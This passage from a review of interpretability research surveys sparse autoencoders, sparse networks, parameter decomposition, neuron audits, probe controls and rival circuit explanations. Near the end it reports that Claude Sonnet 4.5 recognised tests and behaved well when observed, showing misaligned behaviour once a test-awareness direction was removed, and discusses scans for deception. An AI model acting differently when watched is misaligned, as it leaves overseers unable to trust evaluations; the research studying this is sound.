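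In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly. Probes that could use only a few of an autoencoder's dictionary entries did worse, especially on the unfamiliar messages. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, as part of a wider move away from full reverse-engineering that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. The comparison favours the linear probe because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. A dictionary might still be better at revealing a concept nobody thought to label. But if its entries lose information about harmful intent that the activations contain, the dictionary is not a complete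 list of what the model represents.

Counting the entries that people can name doesn't measure coverage either. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using statistics that were standard at the time. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem. They cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A researcher who reports that most entries in a dictionary are interpretable should also report the figure for an untrained network.

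### Networks trained to have few connections

Another option is to train a network whose parts are simple from the start, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. In November 2025, Gao and others at OpenAI published results for small transformers that had most of their weights fixed at zero and were trained on Python code. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

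They gave the networks 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the loss on the task within a fixed limit. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuits in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The copied signal determines which mark the network produces.

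A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as an ordinary network of the same ability, and the team had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The figure of 16 also describes circuits for 20 tasks that the researchers chose for their simplicity, so it doesn't measure how much of a network they understand. A sparse network is also a new model, so understanding how it closes quotation marks doesn't show how GPT-4 does so unless someone can establish that the two use the same method. Gao's team began to address this by training sparse networks together with translations to and from the activations of an existing dense one.

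### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition works on an existing network but divides its weights instead of its activations. The latest version is VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

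W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece of the matrix takes the dot product of the input with one vector, v, and multiplies the result by another vector, u. Suppose v₁ = (1, 0), u₁ = (3, 1), v₂ = (0, 1) and u₂ = (0, 2). For the input (2, 0), the first piece contributes 2 × (3, 1) = (6, 2) and the second contributes nothing, so we could delete the second piece for this input without changing the output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows the method to handle features in superposition.

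There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum. VPD looks for one in which as few pieces as possible matter on any given input, and in which the others can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination. Testing different combinations is important because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose two supposedly unimportant pieces add 5 and −5 to the same logit. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one moves the logit by 5, so an account that ignored them would be wrong. With 30 unimportant pieces, there are already about a billion combinations to check, even without partial removals.

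An earlier version of the method tested random combinations, in which such effects often cancel out. VPD searches for the combination that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it. The same difference between the typical case and the worst case made compact proofs so hard to obtain. The stricter test should make explanations of different inputs fit together. If the pieces left out of each explanation make no difference on that input, researchers can combine many such explanations into a description of the whole network.

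Bushnaq and colleagues report that their method needs fewer active pieces than transcoders do to reproduce the model's behaviour with the same accuracy, and that the pieces are about as easy to interpret. The pieces are also less prone to feature splitting, in which a dictionary breaks one general feature into many specific ones.

The method can also divide attention into pieces, whereas attribution graphs treat attention as fixed. These pieces usually span several attention heads. In the second layer, for example, one piece of the query matrix is active on verbs such as "is" and works with a piece of the key matrix to detect when such a verb follows the word "it". As a further test, the researchers edited the part of the model that predicts emotions by hand, and the edits had predictable effects. Successful edits are good evidence for the pieces involved, but they cover only a small part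 of what the model does.

Size is the main limitation. Before VPD, researchers had applied this kind of decomposition only to toy networks and a single layer of GPT-2 Small. The 67-million-parameter model decomposed with VPD is still about 500 times smaller than the language models in the neuron studies discussed next. Listing a model's pieces also does not fully explain how it works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their list as a basis for further analysis and explain only a few behaviours in detail, including closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her".

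Linsefors (2026), a co-author of the small model's decomposition, notes in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs had to pack in more computations than they have neurons, one would expect more active pieces than neurons. Linsefors thinks that transformers use superposition in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but that it would cause too much interference in the neurons. The count comes from one small model and doesn't show that each piece matches a neuron. But if Linsefors is right, researchers using other approaches could study an MLP's neurons directly.

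### Neurons as they are

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues for describing every part of a large model. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which presented a neuron for cat faces and car fronts, and a circuit in which a car feature spread into dog neurons. Cammarata now calls both examples mistakes, arguing that superposition only makes sense in the dog neurons if a later part of the network recovers the hidden car feature, and that nothing in the network reads the combination of neurons it was spread across. The cat and car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

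One can find something in common between almost any two things after the fact, so the appeal of a shared V shape does not show that it is the explanation. It would be convincing if plain V shapes, with no cat or car in them, also excited the neuron.

The stronger evidence comes from retraining. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions with the same size and data but later improvements to the architecture, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. In the toy models of superposition, by contrast, smaller networks packed more unrelated features together. Both results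 may be correct, because the toy features were unrelated by design, whereas a real network can save space by merging similar things.

For language models, the essay's main figure concerns neuron poles. Neurons in most current language models differ slightly from the ReLU kind. A neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

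SiLU(g) is close to g when g is large and positive, and close to zero when g is large and negative. If g is 3, the activation is 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. The neuron can therefore have one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. These are its two poles.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Part of the difference must come from how interpretability was measured, since the earlier project used a different model, weaker tools and a different standard.

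The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as one job. One neuron began training as a detector of the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts such offshoots as part of the main job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the figure changes with the cut-off for such weak activations and should serve only as a rough guide.

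If an observer is allowed to connect a neuron's uses by any plausible route, almost every neuron will seem to have a single job. The history of the "iy" neuron is better evidence than a list of its uses, because Cammarata can follow it through training and see one use develop from another. Without such a history, the same judges could look at random groups of texts, or at the activations of an untrained network, which would show how often they find a single job where there is none.

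### Three measurements of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by others at Goodfire, reports more precise tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. In the study's best-known result, setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

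That figure measures how few neurons the network mainly relies on for a given token. At each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. They made a new selection for every token, so the 92.2 per cent left out for one token may still matter for others. The figure also does not show that anyone understands the neurons that were kept, because a network could rely on a few neurons at a time and still be very hard to understand.

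The 2.9 per cent rise in loss may also be more serious than it sounds. With the invented numbers from the dictionary example, it would take the loss from 2.0 to 2.06, the loss of a model trained with about a third of the compute. The equivalent share of compute for Qwen depends on how much of its loss is removable.

The other tests measure how good the descriptions are. Language models acting as research agents ran experiments and wrote a description of each neuron they studied. A second model, given only the description, could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, and most random passages mention neither. Passages about Utah or hurricanes would be a harder test of whether the description specifies exactly what the neuron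 responds to.

In the third test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues removed the neuron, put the predicted activations in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

share restored = damage repaired by the prediction / most damage that could be repaired

Suppose that removing a neuron adds 10 units to the loss and that the best possible prediction could take away 8 of them. The descriptions scored 73 per cent, which here would mean taking away about 5.8 units. This is the most demanding of the three tests because the description has to stand in for the neuron, but the test covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that stronger activations are easier to describe.

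The score also applies to neurons removed one at a time, while the rest of the model is intact and can compensate for the error. A complete description would have to replace all the neurons at once. Singh and colleagues came closer when they replaced the neurons of whole layers of OthelloGPT with decision trees and the network remained accurate. In a model as large as Qwen, small errors in hundreds of thousands of neurons could add up, as they did when researchers replaced every MLP of a model with transcoders.

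The descriptions do pass one test that would be hard to pass by luck. A model could use them to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description captures something that excites the neuron, though not necessarily everything that does.

### Larger models need more neurons

All these sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed the test and applied it to 23 open models. It fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

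Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which supports part of Goodfire's case. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many on each token.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
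|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For explaining a prediction, the number of neurons involved matters more than their share of the total. Even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, an explanation of a single token from the largest Gemma 3 model would be 286,000 lines long. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token, but using so few left large error terms.

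The 92.2 per cent also leaves out part of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. Ranking the shared expert's neurons together with the others reduced this to 12 per cent for the same loss, so the model is still sparse, but less so than when the shared expert is left out of the count.

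Another problem is that neurons in experts may seem to respond to only a few kinds of token because the router has already sorted the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used. It has not tested the claim about 90 per cent of poles either, but plans to do so next.

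### How 90 per cent and 0.01 per cent can both be true

Some well-known researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor*, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that the field understands less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work inside, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

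All three reacted before the companion study appeared. The study answers part of the charge that the essay is a hunch, because anyone can now check descriptions of neurons against an open model. It does less to answer Potts's other point.

Hilton's figure is for the best models and Cammarata's is for Qwen3-32B, but different networks can't explain most of the gap. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. The gap becomes less surprising when one considers what each person would count as understanding. Suppose we understand 90 per cent of neurons, and a certain behaviour depends on 100 of them. If the neurons we understand are spread at random, the chance that we understand all 100 is

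0.9¹⁰⁰ = 0.000027

or about 0.003 per cent. Someone who counts neurons would say that we understand 90 per cent of this network, and someone who counts behaviours with no unexplained part would say less than 0.01 per cent. Hilton need not have reasoned this way, and the all-or-nothing count is too harsh, because an account that covers 90 of 100 neurons may predict the behaviour quite well. But the example shows that the unit of counting alone can produce a gap of this size.

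The kind of explanation matters as much as the unit. The label "fires on mentions of Colorado" describes when a neuron is active, but not how earlier layers detect Colorado or how strongly the neuron affects each later layer. Those details are in the weights. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles. Describing each pole in twenty words would take about 66 million words, or one for every 500 weights. Such labels would fall far short of ARC's standard for a complete explanation, which its own researchers have not met even for a network with 432 parameters.

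Labels for single neurons also leave out anything that depends on how the neurons are arranged. For example, someone could correctly describe each feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count the characters in a line and still miss how attention heads compare the count with the line width. Tigges and colleagues trace which neurons drive a given neuron and which ones use its output, but their figures are for neurons in MLPs and provide little information about attention. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

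Coverage also depends on the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people wanted interpretability to anticipate what models do in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions that work on familiar text prove little. It suggests testing them on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on sequences from a randomly generated process with hidden states, whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. The last would be especially useful because researchers can calculate the probabilities the model should assign at each step and check whether the neuron descriptions predict them better than the prompt alone does.

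## When several explanations pass the same test

A high coverage figure means little if the explanations behind it are wrong. Researchers check explanations with probes and interventions, but a wrong explanation can pass these checks. Sometimes several incompatible explanations pass the same check.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word from a language model's activations with 97 per cent accuracy. The activations may represent parts of speech, or they may only identify the word, with the probe having memorised each word's usual part of speech.

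To tell these apart, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random. Each word kept its label wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. No language model could have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

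| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely helped the probe on the real task but made it much better at memorising. Even the linear probe learned most of the random labels, so using a linear probe reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

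Another control changes the network instead of the labels. When Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, the probe was right 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 96.6 per cent for ELMo's second layer. On accuracy alone, that layer seems to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on ELMo relied less on recognising individual words. Méloux and colleagues, who compared interpretability with the dead salmon study, recommend several controls of this kind, such as resetting only one block of a trained network or using a copy from partway through training.

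Control tasks have also been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy for the control task is to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe, since activations that identify a word contain everything needed to look up its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Unlike accuracy, this measure was stable across ten probe settings.

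### Edits that open an unused path

Interventions are supposed to show what a network uses, which no probe can do. But an edit can change the output in the expected way through a path that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

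y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third passes x to the output.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). The part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched values are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for an input of 5, although the third unit has not changed. The patch produces it by using the difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to change the second unit, which never varies in normal runs.

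Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so changes along at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect. Makelov and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences about people giving things to each other. In one example, Mary and John go shopping, John hands something to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, "Mary". Earlier work had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues searched that MLP for a direction that would make the model favour "John" when they patched it from a sentence with the first two names in the opposite order. They then did the same in the residual stream.

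| What they patched | Reduction in the logit gap between the right and wrong names |
|---|---|
| Best direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% |

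If the model normally got the order of the names from the MLP, replacing the MLP's whole activation should have clearly shifted the model's answers the same way. Instead, the model favoured the right name slightly more. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream, however, passed the same checks. They consider edits there safer because everything earlier layers compute at a position passes through the residual stream, so no path can bypass the edit. The main edits to OthelloGPT and TaxiGPT were also in the residual stream.

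Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how a network's representations are arranged. They also argue that removing the ineffective part of a direction is a bad test, because even the third unit in the toy network would fail it. The effective part of that unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

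However, that result depends on using a vector shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues expected that scaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, would strengthen their point, but the scaled patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. The effective part of the suspicious direction also gives 5, so the test rejects neither direction, and we can't tell from the toy network whether the test is a good one.

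They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2, because the MLP edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Their own study of the language model Alpaca had reached about 85 per cent, so they consider 4.2 per cent a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a signal, so one that closes nearly half the gap matters.

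Part of this dispute is about what the edit is supposed to prove. The edit shows that someone can influence GPT-2 through that MLP, but not that GPT-2 normally keeps the order of the names there, and the result for the whole MLP is good evidence that it doesn't. A claim about a world model needs evidence of what the network does when nobody is editing it.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers test an entire algorithm instead of a single feature. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a general theory for such tests, intended to keep interpretability from producing "just-so" stories. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

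Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One possible algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (L) and whether the second pair matches (R), then answers yes if L and R are equal.

| Run | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | yes | no | no |
| D E F F | no | yes | no |
| A A B C, with L taken from D E F F | no | no | yes |

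The last row is an interchange intervention. A researcher performs it on the network by copying the activations that supposedly represent L from the run on D E F F into the run on A A B C. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer changes to yes. Both ordinary runs give no, so the network can't have got this answer by repeating the other run's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

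A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to describe the activations in new coordinates. They then swap the coordinates assigned to L and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation trained to make the swaps match the algorithm as well as possible. Makelov and colleagues used this method to find their direction in the MLP.

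### When any algorithm fits any network

The choice of alignment map φ matters a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under the assumptions below, if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. Their result covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers normally test.

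The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network solves the task. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and each possible answer must be reachable from some activations. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's variables.

Under these assumptions, the map can work much like a lookup table. The activations identify the input exactly, so the map can assign each input whatever coordinates the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map only has to convert the new combination of coordinates into some activations that produce the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

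They also trained such maps in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task about Mary and John. Their algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver's name came first or second. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was close to 100 per cent even for untrained models. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, so a near-perfect score did not show whether the model could do the task.

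Restricting the map to rotations made the test informative again. For the largest model, the score rose roughly in step with the model's performance and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. In a small network trained on the task with four items, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while non-linear maps worked in all three. The restriction therefore also recovered information about which layers made the variables easy to find.

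Sutter and colleagues have no formal argument that linear maps are the right restriction, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. A network may also store information in a way that no rotation can separate. But the restriction still allows for curves, because a group of linear coordinates can contain one, as the six dimensions for Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count do.

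Testing on new cases also helps. The non-linear map scored low when the test sentences used names that weren't in its training data. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable for their order.

### Thousands of circuits in a tiny network

Even with stricter rules about what counts as an explanation, many can fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers with the rest of the network removed. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. When they started from just two candidate algorithms, they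 found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

Two interpretations of a single neuron can both fit every input. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither of its two inputs is true, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we treat any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the cut-off at 1.5.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond four didn't reduce it significantly further. These totals count two circuits separately even if they differ by only one connection, and a task with only four basic inputs can't rule out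 many explanations. But the problem persisted in a larger task. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

### Separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections between attention heads and MLPs that could do the task with the names when all other connections were set to zero. To find a rival circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always favoured the right name. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1 per cent of all those in either circuit. After 20 searches, the circuits had only 11 connections in common, although their average accuracy was 99.6 per cent.

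Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use, but their own figures give some reason for doubt. With the first circuit removed from the full model, all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained, yet the model chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Either those 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. In the second case, the circuit may be one that GPT-2 contains but doesn't normally use, much like the unused path in the MLP.

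How researchers switch off the rest of the model also changes what they find. Chen and colleagues tested ACDC, an automated method that removes connections one at a time, and varied the order in which it examined attention heads.

| Replacement for removed connections | Average connections kept | Accuracy | Share of connections found in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 353 | 90.8% | 29% |
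| Zero | 2,195 | 87.5% | 4% |

Replacing activations outside a circuit with ones from another prompt preserves general information, such as that the next word should be a name. Setting the activations to zero removes this information too, so the circuit needs more parts to supply it. A circuit's size and score therefore depend partly on the ablation method, and studies that use different methods may not be comparable.

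### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can test circuit methods on a network whose mechanism somebody designed. Tracr, a compiler published in 2023, turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the right circuit. Some benchmarks, such as MIB, have no single correct circuit and instead give higher scores to circuits that perform well with few parts.

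Chen and colleagues object that both kinds of benchmark assume a task has one privileged mechanism. This assumption is reasonable for a compiled network, and a method that fails on one is hard to trust elsewhere. But success there may not carry over to trained networks, which can contain several overlapping ways to do the same thing. Benchmarks that reward small circuits have a further problem, because the smallest working circuit may contain nothing the model depends on. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7 per cent of the time, yet removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy above 99 per cent.

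### Ways to choose between explanations

Limiting complexity works well against flexible probes and alignment maps, but less well for choosing between circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they see little reason to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron. In the dead salmon paper, Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend restricting explanations when they are too flexible, and using targeted interventions to test the network further when it has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour.

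More demanding tests seem to make the circuits that pass them more alike. When Chen and colleagues required circuits only to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits from one search method shared about 6 per cent of their connections. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the figure was 34 per cent.

Correct predictions in new situations are also good evidence, but an explanation that makes them can still be wrong about the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects and places, and it still worked. A different kind of test, replacing the whole activation, showed that the explanation was wrong.

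Agreement between methods is more convincing when they rely on different information. Makelov and colleagues found one direction in the residual stream by searching for an effect on the output, and another by calculating which direction would most shift the attention of the heads that copy names. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions. Both methods assume a linear direction, so their agreement can't test that assumption. Barez and colleagues propose judging mechanistic claims on five dimensions instead of by a single score.

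Some rival explanations may also be true at different levels of description, as the clock and pizza methods may be for modular addition. The neuron that seems to compute both OR and AND is a simple case, because it adds its inputs and each label describes part of what the sum can show. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level, so we can't assume that a difference in level reconciles all rival explanations.

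Researchers may not need to identify a single circuit to support a claim about a world model. Two circuits could compute the same board in different ways, and the claim would still hold if both used it. Chen and colleagues compared which connections their circuits contained, not what information passed through them, so the two circuits in GPT-2 might still represent the order of the names in the same way.

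## Whether full understanding of large models is attainable, and when it is needed

Researchers can support some claims about a network without explaining most of it. Other claims require explaining nearly all of it, and researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever explain a large model that completely.

### Claims about a part and claims about the whole

Sound evidence about one part of the network can establish that TaxiGPT contains a map and uses it, because this is a claim that something exists. The teleportation experiment provided such evidence, although nobody has described most of the neurons in the network's 48 layers. Those neurons may also do other things, such as following common sequences of turns, but the network would still have a map.

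The claim that OthelloGPT has only heuristics means that no part of the network contains a general method for flipping discs. Even if someone showed that 90 per cent of its 16,384 MLP neurons follow local rules, the other 1,638 could still contain such a method. Jennifer Lin's group was in roughly this position after finding a "bag of heuristics".

The claim "nothing else drives this answer" has the same form but concerns a single output. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku gives "Austin" a logit 10 higher than any other city, and researchers trace 9 of the 10 to the route through Texas. The remaining 1 could be the sum of two larger effects, +6 from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin and −5 from something that suppresses the link. On a slightly different prompt, the suppression might disappear and the memorised link might decide the answer. To rule this out, researchers would have to explain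 the remainder too.

Researchers can occasionally take a shortcut. Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except five frequencies from the output of their addition network, and its predictions improved. They could check this on all 12,769 possible inputs. But nobody can list the possible inputs to a language model, and switching off most of a model may activate circuits that it doesn't normally use.

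The distinction matters for safety. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "brain scan" that would detect problems such as a tendency to deceive. The scan could detect a problem by finding just one mechanism, but it would have to cover the whole model to guarantee that the model has no such problem.

A scan can still be useful without a guarantee if researchers know how often it misses things. Suppose that one model in ten has a certain hidden problem, and that the scan finds 90 per cent of such problems and raises no false alarms. The chance that a model has the problem after passing the scan is

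0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.011

or about 1 per cent. Researchers could estimate the detection rate from exercises like one that Amodei describes, in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one of them succeeded, and some used interpretability tools. The estimate would be too optimistic, though, if flaws that arise by themselves are harder to find than planted ones.

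### Two laboratories change direction

In 2021, researchers at Anthropic compared their work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. testingthewaters recalls that they hoped it might even help them anticipate safety problems in future models. Two of the best-known interpretability teams have since moved away from complete reverse-engineering.

In December 2025, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had changed direction. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own, and wrote that "near-complete reverse-engineering still feel[s] far out of reach". One reason was that when researchers remove part of a model, other parts may compensate (self-repair), so the experiment understates what the removed part does. Another was that models now write long chains of reasoning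 and use outside tools. Each output becomes part of the next input, so an explanation of one token covers only a small step of the behaviour. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead".

The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real goal. It tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the vector from a single pair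 of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

This is a good example of how much researchers can do with a very incomplete account. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the original score of zero. But 8 per cent may not be the model's true rate, because part of it may come from something else that subtracting the vector disturbed. Smith and colleagues describe such side effects as a core difficulty.

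Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the past year, the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction.

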